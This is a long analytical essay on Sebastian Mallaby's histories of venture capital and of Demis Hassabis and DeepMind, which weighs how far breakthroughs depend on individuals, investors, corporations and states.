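# Sebastian Mallaby on individuals, institutions and how technological breakthroughs happen

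## Mallaby's two books and the question they share

Sebastian Mallaby (born 1964) is a British journalist who writes long, heavily reported books about finance, technology and the people who run them. He spent thirteen years at *The Economist*, with postings in southern Africa, Japan and Washington, and eight at *The Washington Post*. He is now a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute. Two of his six books deal with where new technology comes from. *The Power Law* (2022) is a history of venture capital, the money that investors put into young, unproven companies in return for part-ownership, usually along with advice and introductions. *The Infinity Machine* (2026) is a biography of Demis Hassabis, the scientist and entrepreneur who co-founded the AI company DeepMind. The first is mostly about networks of investors and the second mostly about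 one man, so a reader of both may wonder how much a breakthrough depends on particular people and how much on the institutions around them.

A power law is a distribution so uneven that a few cases account for most of the total. Venture returns follow one. A critical review in The New Republic gives the example of a fund that loses nine of its ten investments and still does very well because the tenth pays back a hundred times what it cost. The paperback edition of *The Power Law* (Mallaby, 2023) traces the history of venture capital from the financier Arthur Rock in the 1950s through Apple, Cisco, Google and Facebook to the Chinese venture firms and the excesses at Uber and WeWork. It opens with Patrick Brown, a Stanford geneticist who in 2010 was digging up wild clover behind his house. The roots contain heme, an iron-carrying molecule that Brown thought could make a vegetable burger taste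 of meat. Mallaby writes that in most places and at most times the idea would have come to nothing. Brown lived close to the investors of Sand Hill Road, and he soon raised $3 million.

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Peter Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, provided early money. Google bought the company in 2014. Two years later, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on AlphaFold, a later system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab, Google DeepMind. He held that post when Mallaby's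 *The Infinity Machine* came out in March 2026, but his job changed that August.

Mallaby tells this story in twenty chapters, from Hassabis's childhood as a chess prodigy to Google's recovery after OpenAI, a rival lab, released ChatGPT. In Brunswick Review's *Can a Great Person Be Good?*, he described the book's theme as the question of whether someone with such a consequential technology in his hands can stay good while running a large company.

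Mallaby does not seem to have set out one theory to cover both books, so readers have to infer one, but the contrast between the books is clear. *The Power Law* opens with a remark by the British investor Matt Clifford, who complains of Silicon Valley's "cult of the individual" and says that those individuals "represent the triumph of the network". Four years later, Mallaby wrote that "a remarkably small number of people" were willing a new kind of intelligence into the world, a line that appears in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. Both could be true, since a network may determine which few people get the chance, and those few may then matter a great deal.

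### How Mallaby researched the books

For *The Power Law*, Mallaby needed access to an industry that saw no reason to talk to him. Michael Moritz of Sequoia Capital, perhaps the most successful venture firm, told him at their first meeting that Sequoia needed no publicity and had no interest in giving away its methods. Mallaby said on the podcast Manifold, in the episode *Sebastian Mallaby*, that he then spent about three years interviewing everyone who used to work at Sequoia, the investors who had sat on company boards with its partners, and founders it had backed. After that, he got an introduction to a different leader of the firm, who agreed, and he did far more than fifteen interviews with Sequoia partners. According to another podcast, What Got You There, secretive firms also gave him internal records and memos. The firms that gave him access included Kleiner Perkins, Accel, Benchmark,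 Andreessen Horowitz and two Chinese firms, Qiming and Capital Today. The project took five years.

Mallaby started *The Infinity Machine* with a person. He kept meeting Hassabis at technology conferences while working on the venture capital book, and thought he would make a great character. "I always look for the subject and the personality", he told Ferriss (2026), in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*. He pitched the book to Hassabis in early November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out and turned a fringe subject into a mainstream one. They then met about once a month for two hours, often in an upstairs room of a north London pub, and talked for more than thirty hours in total. Mallaby also interviewed about a hundred other insiders, including people with reason to be unkind, such as Suleyman, who was by then estranged from Hassabis, and Ilya Sutskever, a former chief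 scientist at OpenAI.

Access on this scale reveals facts that no public record contains. Outsiders could see that Founders Fund had invested in DeepMind, but not that its partners fought over the investment as the sums grew, or that the firm pulled out of leading DeepMind's third funding round at the last minute after one partner, Luke Nosek, had promised Hassabis it would lead. Talking to many people about the same events also lets an author compare their accounts.

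It also has drawbacks. Mallaby shows his main subjects a draft of what he has written about them. He told Steve Hsu, the host of Manifold, that he promises only to listen, not to make changes, but that he is willing to throw the draft away and start again if he is persuaded. This surely catches errors, but it also gives the investor at the centre of a chapter another chance to argue about emphasis. A founder whom that investor turned down is less likely to get that chance. The New Republic's reviewer thought the result was too close to its sources, with Mallaby repeating much of what venture capitalists say about themselves.

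Hassabis also tried to shape how Mallaby saw him. Before their second meeting he asked Mallaby to read *Ender's Game*, a novel about a boy who saves humanity from aliens, and at dinner he told Mallaby that this was how he saw himself. Mallaby was taken aback, and he tells the story with some amusement, so he had kept his distance. But *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that one evening in April 2026, when Mallaby sat beside Hassabis on a London stage, someone asked whether the world could trust Hassabis. Mallaby answered that he knew him extremely well, after thirty hours of talk and a hundred other interviews, and was very confident that "his values are good".

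Thirty hours of conversation is decent evidence of what a person wants, but much weaker evidence of what he will do when his employer wants something else. Mallaby seems to know this. In the Brunswick interview he said it was "not really that reassuring" that Hassabis, having tried one theory after another of how to make AI safe, ends up asking people to trust him.

The bias that matters most for judging the two books comes from how Mallaby chooses topics, not from friendliness. He picks topics with a strong personality attached because a personality can carry a story. That helps make a book readable, but it is a poor way to find out how much personalities matter. A biography of Hassabis will put him at the centre of events whether or not he caused them, just as a history built on interviews with investors will put investors there.

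### The Greenspan biography

Mallaby wrote about powerful people inside institutions long before he wrote about DeepMind. *The World's Banker* (2004) is about the World Bank under its president James Wolfensohn. *The Man Who Knew* (2016) is a biography of Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from 1987 to 2006. A former colleague of Mallaby's, writing in BusinessWorld, called it a profile of Greenspan "and through him the Federal Reserve". This book too drew on five years of research and close access to its subject. It is the best test of how such access affects Mallaby's judgement, because Greenspan's career was over and had ended badly.

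The financial crisis of 2008 wrecked Greenspan's reputation. Mallaby argues that Greenspan knew bubbles and debt could bring the system down, and rejects the usual explanation that he believed in free markets too much to see the danger. Greenspan even tried to restrain unsafe mortgage lending, but then concentrated on inflation, which was easier to fight. Despite having had access to him, Mallaby concludes, in a passage in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Man Who Knew*, that Greenspan "utterly failed to limit leverage and bubbles". Leverage is investing with borrowed money.

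In Brookings' *Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Alan Greenspan* (2016), Ben Bernanke, who succeeded Greenspan at the Fed, summarized and then disputed Mallaby's explanation of why Greenspan didn't act. Mallaby's explanation depends on how much power Greenspan had. He had little over financial regulation, because other agencies, lobbyists and Congress constrained him, and Mallaby's best guess is that a tougher man would have achieved no more. But he had "untrammeled power" over interest rates, so Mallaby holds him responsible for not keeping them higher in 1998–99 and again in 2004–05. Mallaby attributes this failure largely to a passive character, which he traces to an absent father and an overpowering mother.

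Bernanke disagreed with nearly every step. He pointed out that the Fed already had fairly broad powers over bank supervision and consumer protection, and could have used them more aggressively without anyone's permission. Greenspan began preparing the ground for interest rate increases in January 2004, and the Fed then raised rates at seventeen meetings in a row while house prices kept climbing. Bernanke had earlier published a study finding that the Fed would have had to raise rates by eight percentage points to control the boom and bust. He also saw no need to bring in the parents. Greenspan had cleaned up after one financial scare after another, starting with the crash of 1987, without serious damage to the wider economy, and Greenspan expected to be able to do it again.

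Bernanke is hardly neutral, since he sat on the Fed's board from 2002 to 2005 and would share some of the blame, but he has the stronger argument about psychology. If experience and the evidence available at the time explain a decision, a biographer who turns to the subject's childhood to explain it gives character too much weight. That habit is worth remembering when the subject is Hassabis. Mallaby is right, though, to ask what a person had the power to do before blaming him for not doing it. That question applies directly to Hassabis, who, as Mallaby describes him, understands the dangers of AI and may not be able to contain them.

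The two biographies differ in timing. One reviewer quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations thought that a Greenspan biography written in 2006 would have had to be a hagiography. *The Infinity Machine* is closer to that hypothetical book than to the Greenspan biography Mallaby actually wrote, because its subject was still at work when it appeared. Digitopoly's *Book review* (2026) warned that its chapters on the 2020s lack hindsight and will date quickly.

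### Three questions and four forces

People who say that individuals drive technology may mean that a breakthrough would never have happened without a certain person. Such counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened without some person or thing, are hard to check because nobody can rerun history, though dates can sometimes settle small ones. When Ferriss asked whether Hassabis would have built DeepMind if he had never read *Ender's Game*, Mallaby said yes, because Hassabis read it at around thirty and had wanted to build powerful AI since he was about seventeen. Dates can't settle the larger question of whether AI would have got where it is without Hassabis.

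They may be making the weaker claim that without this person the breakthrough would have come later or in another form. For a dangerous technology, timing and form could be most of what matters. A delay of five years, or a first version built by a public laboratory instead of a company, might change who gets hurt.

Or they may be talking about who controls a technology once it exists. Steering a technology means deciding what it is for, how fast to build it and with what safeguards, and this takes different powers from inventing it.

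Four kinds of actor compete for the credit on each question:

- Individuals are the scientists and founders who have an idea and push it through.
- Investors here are mainly venture capitalists, who pay before there is a product and bring contacts as well as cash. *The Power Law* is largely a case for them.
- Corporations are established firms that can buy a young company and carry its bills. Mallaby reckons that Google put close to a billion dollars a year into DeepMind's research in the decade after the purchase.
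- States pay for research that no company will fund, buy the results, and can regulate or forbid.

States are easy to leave out of a story about founders. Digitopoly's reviewer says Mallaby is right to praise the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose ImageNet collection of labelled pictures helped set off the neural-network breakthrough of 2012. But the reviewer complains that he never mentions that the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, gave her half a million dollars in 2009 when no one else would. Universities don't fit neatly into any of the four categories, but they are closest to states because governments pay for so much of their research.

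Mallaby himself compares Hassabis with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos that built the atom bomb, and the bomb shows how much the answers can differ. Oppenheimer may have had a large effect on when it arrived, but the state made it possible and controlled it. The bomb would almost certainly have existed without him. Chemists in Berlin had split uranium in 1938, physicists in several countries saw what that might lead to, and the American government had begun its project before it gave him the laboratory. Without him, though, the bomb would quite possibly have come later. Colleagues credited his leadership with much of the project's speed, and a bomb that was a year late would have missed the war. He had almost no control over what followed. President Truman and the military decided how to use the bomb. When Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build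 the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, Truman ordered one anyway, and in 1954 the government took away Oppenheimer's security clearance.

Mallaby has given an answer of this kind about Hassabis. He said in the Brunswick interview that if Hassabis quit and became a professor at Princeton, the world would be no safer, because somebody else would run Google DeepMind. That is a judgement about control in 2026, and Hassabis could still have been very hard to replace in 2010.

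## The Power Law: why breakthroughs come from networks of investors

*The Power Law* looks at new technology from the side of the people who pay for it. The investor who gave Patrick Brown $3 million for his vegetable burger was Vinod Khosla, an engineer who had co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems in 1982, lost his job there and turned to venture capital. Khosla thought that even a one-in-a-hundred chance of success made the burger worth backing. Mallaby opens with him because he takes the venture capitalist's way of thinking to an extreme, and draws from him a general argument that runs roughly like this:

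1. Nobody can forecast radical change by extrapolating from past data. People can only discover it, by running experiments.
2. Radical ideas tend to come from outsiders. Experts are better at small improvements.
3. A few successes pay for all the failures, so it is rational to back ideas that will probably fail.
4. A network of venture capitalists can give a young company much of what a corporation would give it, such as money, staff and customers, but stops paying when the company fails a market test.
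5. These networks have therefore done more for applied science than corporate laboratories, lone tinkerers or governments that try to pick winners.

The word "applied" matters because Mallaby grants that most of the inventions came from elsewhere. Bell Labs made the first transistor in New Jersey, IBM built the first smartphone in Florida, the first personal computer came from New Mexico, and the first internet search engine came from Montreal. Silicon Valley was better than anywhere else at turning such inventions into products that sold in huge numbers. So his argument is mostly about when a technology reaches people and in what form, and much less about whether anyone would have invented it.

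### What a long shot has to pay

Khosla routinely backed companies that he thought had a nine-in-ten chance of failing. If failures return nothing, the successes have to return more than ten times the stake on average for the strategy to make money. In practice they have to return more, because the money is tied up for years. An investor who could have earned 10% a year elsewhere would have 2.6 times the original sum after a decade, so the successes would have to return about 26 times the stake to match that. At the one-in-a-hundred odds Khosla had in mind for the burger, $3 million would have to become more than $300 million.

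In the mid-1990s Khosla, then at the venture firm Kleiner Perkins, put $5 million into Juniper Networks, which made internet routers. Kleiner Perkins got back $7 billion, or 1,400 times its stake, so it could have lost 1,399 other bets of the same size and still broken even.

The pattern holds across the industry. Mallaby cites Horsley Bridge, an investment company with stakes in venture funds that backed 7,000 startups between 1985 and 2014. Just 5% of the capital produced 60% of the returns, so a dollar in that top group earned about 28 times as much as a dollar in the rest. Y Combinator, which gives very young companies small sums and some training, calculated in 2012 that three-quarters of its gains had come from 2 of its 280 companies. By contrast, the best 5% of industry groups in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, accounted for only 9% of the index's performance in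 2018.

So the arithmetic behind the claim about bold bets holds only for someone who can make many of them. Ten independent bets at one-in-ten odds have a 35% chance of all failing, while fifty have about a half-percent chance. A founder has only one bet, and Mallaby conceded on Manifold that the investor is in the more comfortable position. Much of his case is that venture capitalists pass some of that comfort on by paying for the attempt, coaching the founder, and telling nervous engineers they will find them a job at another startup if this one fails. The Computer History Museum's *A Courage Machine* (2022) quotes his phrase for this, "a machine for manufacturing courage". Hsu, who hosts Manifold and has founded venture-backed companies, was less impressed. He said this was what venture capitalists tell founders, who may discover five years later that plenty of risk remained.

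Profits this uneven show who captured the value of a technology, but not who caused it. Cisco, the dominant maker of routers, turned down a chance to invest alongside Khosla in Cerent, another of his companies, so he put in $8 million alone. Cisco offered $300 million for Cerent in December 1998 and agreed to pay $7 billion the following August. Cerent's sales were growing fast, but its equipment can hardly have become 23 times as useful in eight months. Much of the increase presumably came from the high price of anything to do with the internet in 1999. To make a counterfactual claim about Khosla, we would need to know how long the world would have waited for faster networks without him, and we can't work that out from either price.

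The same problem affects the statistic Mallaby likes best. Fewer than 1% of new American companies get venture money, he said on Manifold, yet those that did account for three-quarters of the market value created in 25 years. But venture capitalists look for companies that will become valuable, so the ones they choose should do better than average even if the investors add nothing. A fairer test would compare companies that narrowly got funding with similar ones that narrowly missed it.

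### Forecasts, outsiders and luck

Mallaby's best example of a bet on the unforeseeable is an extrapolation. Khosla had watched the use of semiconductors, and later of the cables that link office computers, grow slowly and then explode, and he bet that internet traffic would do the same. Mallaby reports this himself, and adds that Khosla had no precise idea what people would do with the extra capacity. It seems right to claim, more modestly, that investors can sometimes see a trend coming but have to discover by trial which products and companies will come out of it.

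Accel, a venture firm founded in 1983, used a method it called the "prepared mind". Its partners worked out in advance which businesses a new technology would need, then looked for founders who wanted to build them. Mallaby cited this on Manifold as evidence that success in venture capital takes skill. He thought luck was only part of the explanation. In the argument for luck, as he described it, one or two out of a hundred new investors will have early hits by chance, and their reputation will then attract the best founders, which leads to more success. He also pointed to firms' working habits as evidence of skill. Sequoia, for instance, makes its investors write down what would happen to a startup if everything went right, because people are embarrassed to sound that hopeful and tend to fear losses more than they value gains.

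Finding these habits at successful firms doesn't prove that they caused the success. Kleiner Perkins also had a thesis, that clean energy would be the next great wave, and lost heavily on it in the 2000s. Mallaby argues that this happened because the partners with enough standing to say no to John Doerr, the firm's leading figure, had left, and because the government didn't put a price on carbon emissions when it had seemed about to.

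The claim about outsiders is the weakest of the five. Khosla says he can't think of one major innovation in thirty or forty years that came from experts, and points out that Amazon, not Walmart, changed shopping and SpaceX, not Boeing, changed space flight. But his examples are outsiders to an industry who often know the underlying science extremely well. Brown was new to the food business but was one of the world's leading geneticists. The founders of Digital Equipment, the Boston computer company that became the first great venture success, had helped develop an early transistor computer at a military-backed laboratory.

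Established companies also manage radical change more often than Khosla allows. Seabright (2022), in *Please sir, can I have quite a lot more?*, pointed out that Apple was a large, mature company when it developed the iPhone, which destroyed the market for Apple's own iPod. Seabright, an economist at Toulouse, liked Mallaby's book but thought it left the impression that only venture capitalists can finance disruptive innovation. He noted that many established firms had leading parts in the Covid vaccine effort, although Moderna, which made one of the vaccines, was a venture-backed startup.

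### A third institution beside markets and corporations

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist at all, if markets are so good at coordinating people. He answered that using a market is costly, because buyers have to find sellers, haggle and write contracts. A company avoids these costs by hiring people and telling them what to do, and it grows until organising one more task inside costs as much as buying it outside. Economists have since thought mainly in terms of markets, which coordinate people through prices, and corporations, which do so through managers.

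An unproven idea fits badly into either a market or a corporation. Seabright explains why banks and stock exchanges are poorly suited to funding one. If nine borrowers in ten will default, a bank has to collect ten times its loan from the tenth, and that interest rate of 900% would ruin the tenth borrower too. A startup can't easily sell shares on a stock exchange either, because the public has too little information about it. Inside a corporation, a manager can simply decide to fund the project, but its survival then depends on one executive's judgement and on office politics.

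Mallaby places the venture-capital network between the market and the corporation and calls it a third great institution of modern capitalism. Investors act like corporate managers when they choose projects, recruit engineers and mention a startup to possible customers. But they provide money for only a limited period, typically six to nine months, he said on Manifold. After that the company has to sell more shares, and if nobody wants them at an acceptable price, it usually closes. Resources go to promising ideas without a large market, and bad ideas lose their funding sooner than they might inside a big company.

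The network also helps investors decide whom to trust. Mallaby told Kalyanpur in *An interview with Sebastian Mallaby* that Israel's technology industry is so strong partly because many of its people served in the same military unit, so anyone can quickly check whether a stranger deserves backing. But investors who depend on people vouching for each other will miss those whom nobody in the network knows. By Mallaby's own figures, women made up 16% of investing partners at American venture firms in 2020, and Black people about 3%. He thinks the profit motive pushes investors to widen their circle. He may be right, but that these shares were still so low after sixty years suggests the effect is slow.

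A more serious problem is that the market test measures what the next investor believes. William Janeway, a long-time venture investor who teaches economics at Cambridge, reviewed the book for Project Syndicate (2022). He counted $330 billion invested in American venture deals in 2021, about $250 billion of it from newcomers who checked little and promised not to ask for board seats. In a market like that, almost anything can pass the test, and WeWork and Uber kept raising money long after their early backers began to worry. Mallaby describes these cases at length and blames the later investors more than the model. But the ability to stop failures is half of what makes his third institution special, and that ability appears to depend on money being fairly scarce.

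### Arthur Rock and the eight engineers

The book's founding story shows all three institutions at work. In 1956 William Shockley, who shared the Nobel Prize for the transistor, set up a laboratory near Stanford and hired some of the best young researchers in the field. He was a terrible boss who fired people in public, posted salaries on a noticeboard and once demanded that his staff take lie detector tests. In 1957 a group of them asked Arnold Beckman, the businessman who owned the laboratory, to take Shockley out of management. Beckman agreed and then lost his nerve, so the corporation had failed them. Each of them could have found a good position elsewhere on the job market, but they wanted to stay together.

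One of them, Eugene Kleiner, wrote to his father's stockbroker in New York to ask whether a company might hire the whole team. The broker was about to retire and passed the letter to Arthur Rock, a young colleague who had recently raised money for a maker of transistors. Rock flew to San Francisco and told the engineers over dinner that they should start their own company, which none of them had thought of doing. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, always called himself an "accidental entrepreneur" who had needed a push. The engineers got about $1.4 million and founded Fairchild Semiconductor. By 2014, about 70% of the publicly traded technology companies in the Valley could trace their ancestry to it.

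In Mallaby's account, the eight were already leaving Shockley, which is more careful than retellings in which Rock persuades them to go. Without Rock, they would probably have ended up as a research group inside an established firm, perhaps in another part of the country. He changed the form of the venture and who owned it. Reason's *How Venture Capital Made the Future* calls him a mixture of consigliere and connector, which is about right.

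The Power Law uses personalities to make an argument about networks. Rock matters in the book because he linked engineers in California to money in New York, and Matt Clifford's line about the triumph of the network fits him. Mallaby says such connections turn a collection of clever people into an inventive network and explain much of why some regions are more creative than others.

Mallaby compares Rock with Georges Doriot, a Harvard professor who ran a Boston investment company called American Research and Development and had most of the modern ideas about venture capital before Rock did. Doriot backed ambitious technologists, advised them and introduced them to each other. In 1957 he invested in Digital Equipment, which eventually produced about 80% of his company's gains. But he had set up his company as a public one, which brought constant trouble with regulators, and he disliked paying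 his staff for success. One employee who did much to take a company public got a $2,000 raise, while that company's chief executive became worth $10 million. Few people copied Doriot. He had the right ideas but failed to start an industry because he had the wrong legal structure and incentives, which suggests that the institution mattered more than the visionary.

But Fairchild's history fits the theory poorly in one respect, because there was hardly any venture-capital network in 1957. A broker had the idea, but the money came from a corporation, Fairchild Camera and Instrument, which made aerial cameras, many of them for the military. It took an option to buy the new company outright and used it two years later. The first order came from IBM, which needed transistors for a bomber's computer, so the Pentagon was the customer behind the first sale.

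### The state's part in Silicon Valley

Mallaby thinks Silicon Valley took the lead because it had a bolder kind of investor. He rejects the common view that the government created the Valley, and his evidence is Boston. In the 1950s, he writes, the military worked with industry mainly on the East Coast, and millions of dollars in federal money went to Pentagon-backed laboratories around Boston. More than a hundred startups had come out of those laboratories by the end of the 1960s. He argues that if defence contracts or a great university decided where technology companies flourish, Cambridge, Massachusetts, would have become the world's technology centre.

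This is a good argument about why the two places differed, but it doesn't show that the public money was unimportant. Both places could have needed that money even if it doesn't explain why one did better than the other.

Janeway's Project Syndicate review is mainly about the government spending that came before venture capital. He argues that venture capitalists have put nearly all their money into computing and biomedicine because the Defense Department and the National Institutes of Health, respectively, had already spent billions there. They paid for the research, and the government then helped to create a market by buying the results, which pushed costs down and made the products reliable. Even Silicon Valley's name reflects the military's influence. For years engineers preferred to make transistors from germanium, but it tended to fail at high temperatures, and the Air Force insisted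 on silicon for its aircraft. Varian, one of the early electronics firms near Stanford, made 90% of its sales to the military in 1959. By the time the famous venture firms arrived, the region had skilled engineers and advanced factories that defence contracts had largely paid for.

Janeway contrasts computing with clean energy. Venture capitalists were keen on clean energy, but the government supported it far less than it had supported computing, and the investors lost their money. One failure can't prove his theory, especially as Kleiner Perkins had problems of its own, but it fits that theory better than one in which investors' boldness is the deciding factor.

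He also complains that Mallaby almost ignores biotechnology, which receives about a quarter of venture investment. The omission matters because biotechnology complicates the picture of investors who will gamble on anything. Venture capitalists accept enormous scientific risk and keep funding a new drug that may earn nothing for ten or twelve years because public programmes and insurers remove most of the commercial risk. These buyers will almost certainly purchase the drug if it works and regulators approve it.

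Janeway has a rival explanation for how the Valley overtook Boston. Boston's computer makers built closed systems, with parts specific to each brand. An engineer trained at Digital Equipment had to start over at a competitor, and a new company had to invent everything from the processor to the software. In the 1980s open standards changed this. IBM built its personal computer from parts that others could also buy, and the Unix operating system spread freely. Startups in California, including Khosla's Sun, could now make one piece of a system and rely on others for the rest. Mallaby dates the Valley's victory to the same decade and credits investors who took more risks and moved faster than Boston's. The two causes are hard to separate and probably worked together, since open standards made small companies viable and venture capital paid for many of them.

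Janeway is not a neutral judge either, since he is a special limited partner at Warburg Pincus, a New York firm, and one of his complaints is that the book neglects East Coast investors. But historians have made the same case about public money. McCray's *Silicon Valley* (2019), a review of *The Code*, Margaret O'Mara's history of the region, described the federal government as the tailwind behind the region's rise.

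The economist Mariana Mazzucato goes further in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013). She argues that the American state has often been the boldest investor, funding risky research long before private investors would. Her best-known example is the iPhone, which relies on the internet, satellite positioning and other technologies that public agencies funded. On this view, venture capitalists invest late, after much of the uncertainty has gone, and keep most of the reward.

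When Kalyanpur put Mazzucato's view to him, Mallaby conceded much of it. He said that basic research, scientific training and sensible patent rules are the government's job, and that some projects, such as semiconductor factories, need more capital than ordinary venture firms can supply. He also credited California law, under which employers can't enforce agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor. But he rejected the conclusion that venture capital is therefore unimportant or suspect. He said that people who had rightly stopped believing that investors do everything were now making the opposite mistake about the state. His position is reasonable, but milder than the claim in the book's introduction that networks have outdone every rival. A government that pays for the science and trains the scientists is closer to a supplier of those networks than a rival they have beaten.

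### Competition among nations

In the book's conclusion, according to Prospect's *The quiet revolutionaries who transformed capitalism*, Mallaby advises governments to offer tax breaks instead of direct subsidies, to give visas freely to foreign scientists and entrepreneurs, and above all to improve the incentives for people who work at startups. He opposes putting public money into venture funds, as China has done with its "guidance funds", because managers who don't have to earn a market return have little reason to choose investments well. However, he told Kalyanpur that he favours much higher taxes on wealth and inheritance and doubts that they would slow innovation.

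Mallaby ends by calling American venture capital "an enduring pillar of national power". Janeway thinks this gets history backwards, since national power, in the form of military budgets, came first and made venture capital possible. Both can be true, because the Pentagon helped to create the industry in the 1950s and the companies that venture capitalists built now contribute to American strength.

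China is Mallaby's main evidence that the venture capital model works outside the United States. In the late 1990s Shirley Lin of Goldman Sachs was the first investor to back Alibaba, the online retailer. American lawyers gave Chinese startups parent companies in the Cayman Islands so that they could offer employees shares, which an ordinary Chinese firm could not do. Alibaba used shares to hire a senior engineer away from Yahoo. In the same period Lin advised on a government-backed attempt to build a leading Chinese semiconductor company, and Mallaby told Kalyanpur that it didn't work. He treats the two cases as a fair test of venture capital against state planning, but a shopping website needs far less capital than a chip factory, and he himself cites chip factories as too expensive for venture capitalists to build.

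## The Infinity Machine: how much depended on Demis Hassabis

In 2010 Hassabis was the kind of founder *The Power Law* celebrates, with an idea that nearly everyone expected to fail. He had designed computer games, had recently finished a doctorate in neuroscience, and wanted to build AGI in London, where almost nobody would fund it. Mallaby told UX Magazine that he never doubted Hassabis should be at the centre of his AI book. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun had done outstanding science and Sam Altman had built a company, but Hassabis had done both and had started before anything worked.

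### What Mallaby credits to Hassabis

Mallaby likes to say that in 2010 AI couldn't recognise a photograph of a cat. He exaggerates a little, since banks were already using neural networks to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s, but few respectable researchers in 2010 would admit to working on general intelligence. Hassabis bet his career on it when, as Mallaby said in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, everyone in the world who believed in it could have met at one conference in San Francisco.

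Hassabis was not alone, though. Shane Legg had written his doctoral thesis on how to define machine intelligence, and in 2009 he gave a talk predicting superintelligence around 2030. Mallaby told Ferriss that this talk led to the founding of DeepMind. If so, the idea for the company owes about as much to Legg as to Hassabis, whose special talent was getting people to join and fund it.

Mallaby also credits Hassabis with bringing brain science into machine learning. In his doctoral research, Hassabis showed that people with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that handles memory, also struggle to imagine things. DeepMind then hired neuroscientists alongside physicists, mathematicians and engineers. How much the neuroscience contributed to the results is less clear. DeepMind's first success, a program that taught itself to play old Atari video games, stored its past experiences and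 trained on them again later, much as the hippocampus seems to replay the day's events. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had described that technique in 1992.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Mallaby gave a simpler account of DeepMind's advantage. He said that from 2012 the company successfully combined deep learning, in which a neural network finds patterns in large amounts of data, with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

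Hassabis had a large say in what DeepMind worked on. He started with games because a program can play millions of them and the score measures how well it is doing. Later he picked protein folding. Some of his choices went badly. Around 2017 DeepMind built a simulated wilderness called Gaia, on the theory that human intelligence had grown out of dealing with irregular natural surroundings. Computers were too weak for it, and the programs found rewards too rarely to learn anything. He made a much more serious mistake in thinking for years that language models were a dead end.

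Colleagues at Elixir, Hassabis's earlier games company, called him the Jedi because he could look people in the eye and make them believe things. After 2023 he had to run and hold together two former rivals, DeepMind and Google Brain, eight time zones apart. Mallaby says any business-school professor would have expected the merger to fail, yet by late 2025 the combined group's Gemini 3 model had overtaken OpenAI's on the public rankings. But it was Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who decided to merge them.

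### Money, computers and colleagues

Hassabis met Peter Thiel at a conference for AI enthusiasts in San Francisco. He knew that Thiel played chess, so he talked about the balance between the bishop and the knight instead of his company. Thiel invited him home the next day to pitch DeepMind, and Founders Fund eventually paid $2 million for half of the company. Mallaby calls this a derisory sum, but says nobody else was crazy enough to invest.

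Thiel kept some distance, but Luke Nosek was enthusiastic. Nosek had pushed the fund into SpaceX and was looking for the next Elon Musk. When the other partners balked at a company in London, he offered to fly over for the board meetings. Without his enthusiasm, DeepMind might never have got beyond a business plan.

The later rounds were larger, and Nosek's partners wanted to know what the product would be. Hassabis thought the question showed that they hadn't understood that AGI would change every product. After Founders Fund declined to lead the third round, he needed a richer backer. Google was keen, partly because co-founder Larry Page's father had worked on early AI. To hurry Google along, Hassabis went to dinner with Mark Zuckerberg, who said he loved AI and wanted to buy DeepMind. When Hassabis brought up augmented reality and 3D printing, Zuckerberg loved those as well, and Hassabis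 concluded that AI meant nothing special to him. Musk also tried to buy DeepMind, but Hassabis pointed out that Musk didn't have the computers.

Google paid about $650 million for DeepMind, and Hassabis made $136 million from the sale, according to Knowles (2026) in *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*. News of the deal broke in January 2014, after talks that had begun the year before. Mallaby correctly dates the purchase to the beginning of 2014, and *Welcome, Mustafa Suleyman*, from Greylock, a venture firm that later hired DeepMind's third founder, gives the same year. Digitopoly's review for IEEE Micro incorrectly gives 2013.

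Knowles says DeepMind had done nothing of note by then. This is slightly unfair, because it had described its Atari program a few weeks earlier, but all the famous results came later, with Google's funding. Some people in London still complain that Hassabis sold a national champion too early. Mallaby disagrees, because the research needed more capital than an independent company could have raised. Digitopoly's reviewer also found it hard to imagine another path.

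Hassabis also didn't do most of the science himself. Mallaby calls David Silver, a friend from Cambridge, the key player in much of what DeepMind did. John Jumper led the team that built the successful version of AlphaFold, and shared the Nobel Prize for it. Mallaby seems to want readers to notice this. Barrington, in *The Infinity Machine by Sebastian Mallaby (2026)*, points out that Mallaby gives Silver the last word in the book's main text and Hassabis only the epilogue.

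### Whether it would have happened anyway

Many sociologists of science would doubt that any of these people was essential. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. They argued that inventions become more or less inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists. The sociologist Robert Merton later reconciled this theory with genius. He defined a great scientist as someone who alone makes many discoveries that several lesser scientists would otherwise have made between them, which implies that even a genius mostly makes discoveries happen sooner.

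AlphaGo fits this view fairly well. Go has 361 possible opening moves and far too many possible games for any computer to check. AlphaGo used one neural network, trained on about 30 million positions from human games, to suggest promising moves, and another to estimate who was winning. A search program used both to look ahead along a few likely lines. Other people also had most of these parts. Go programmers had relied on that kind of search since about 2006, and Silver had written his doctoral thesis on Go and reinforcement learning before DeepMind existed. In November 2015 two Facebook researchers described a program that combined a neural network with the same kind of search, though it played only at the level of a strong amateur.

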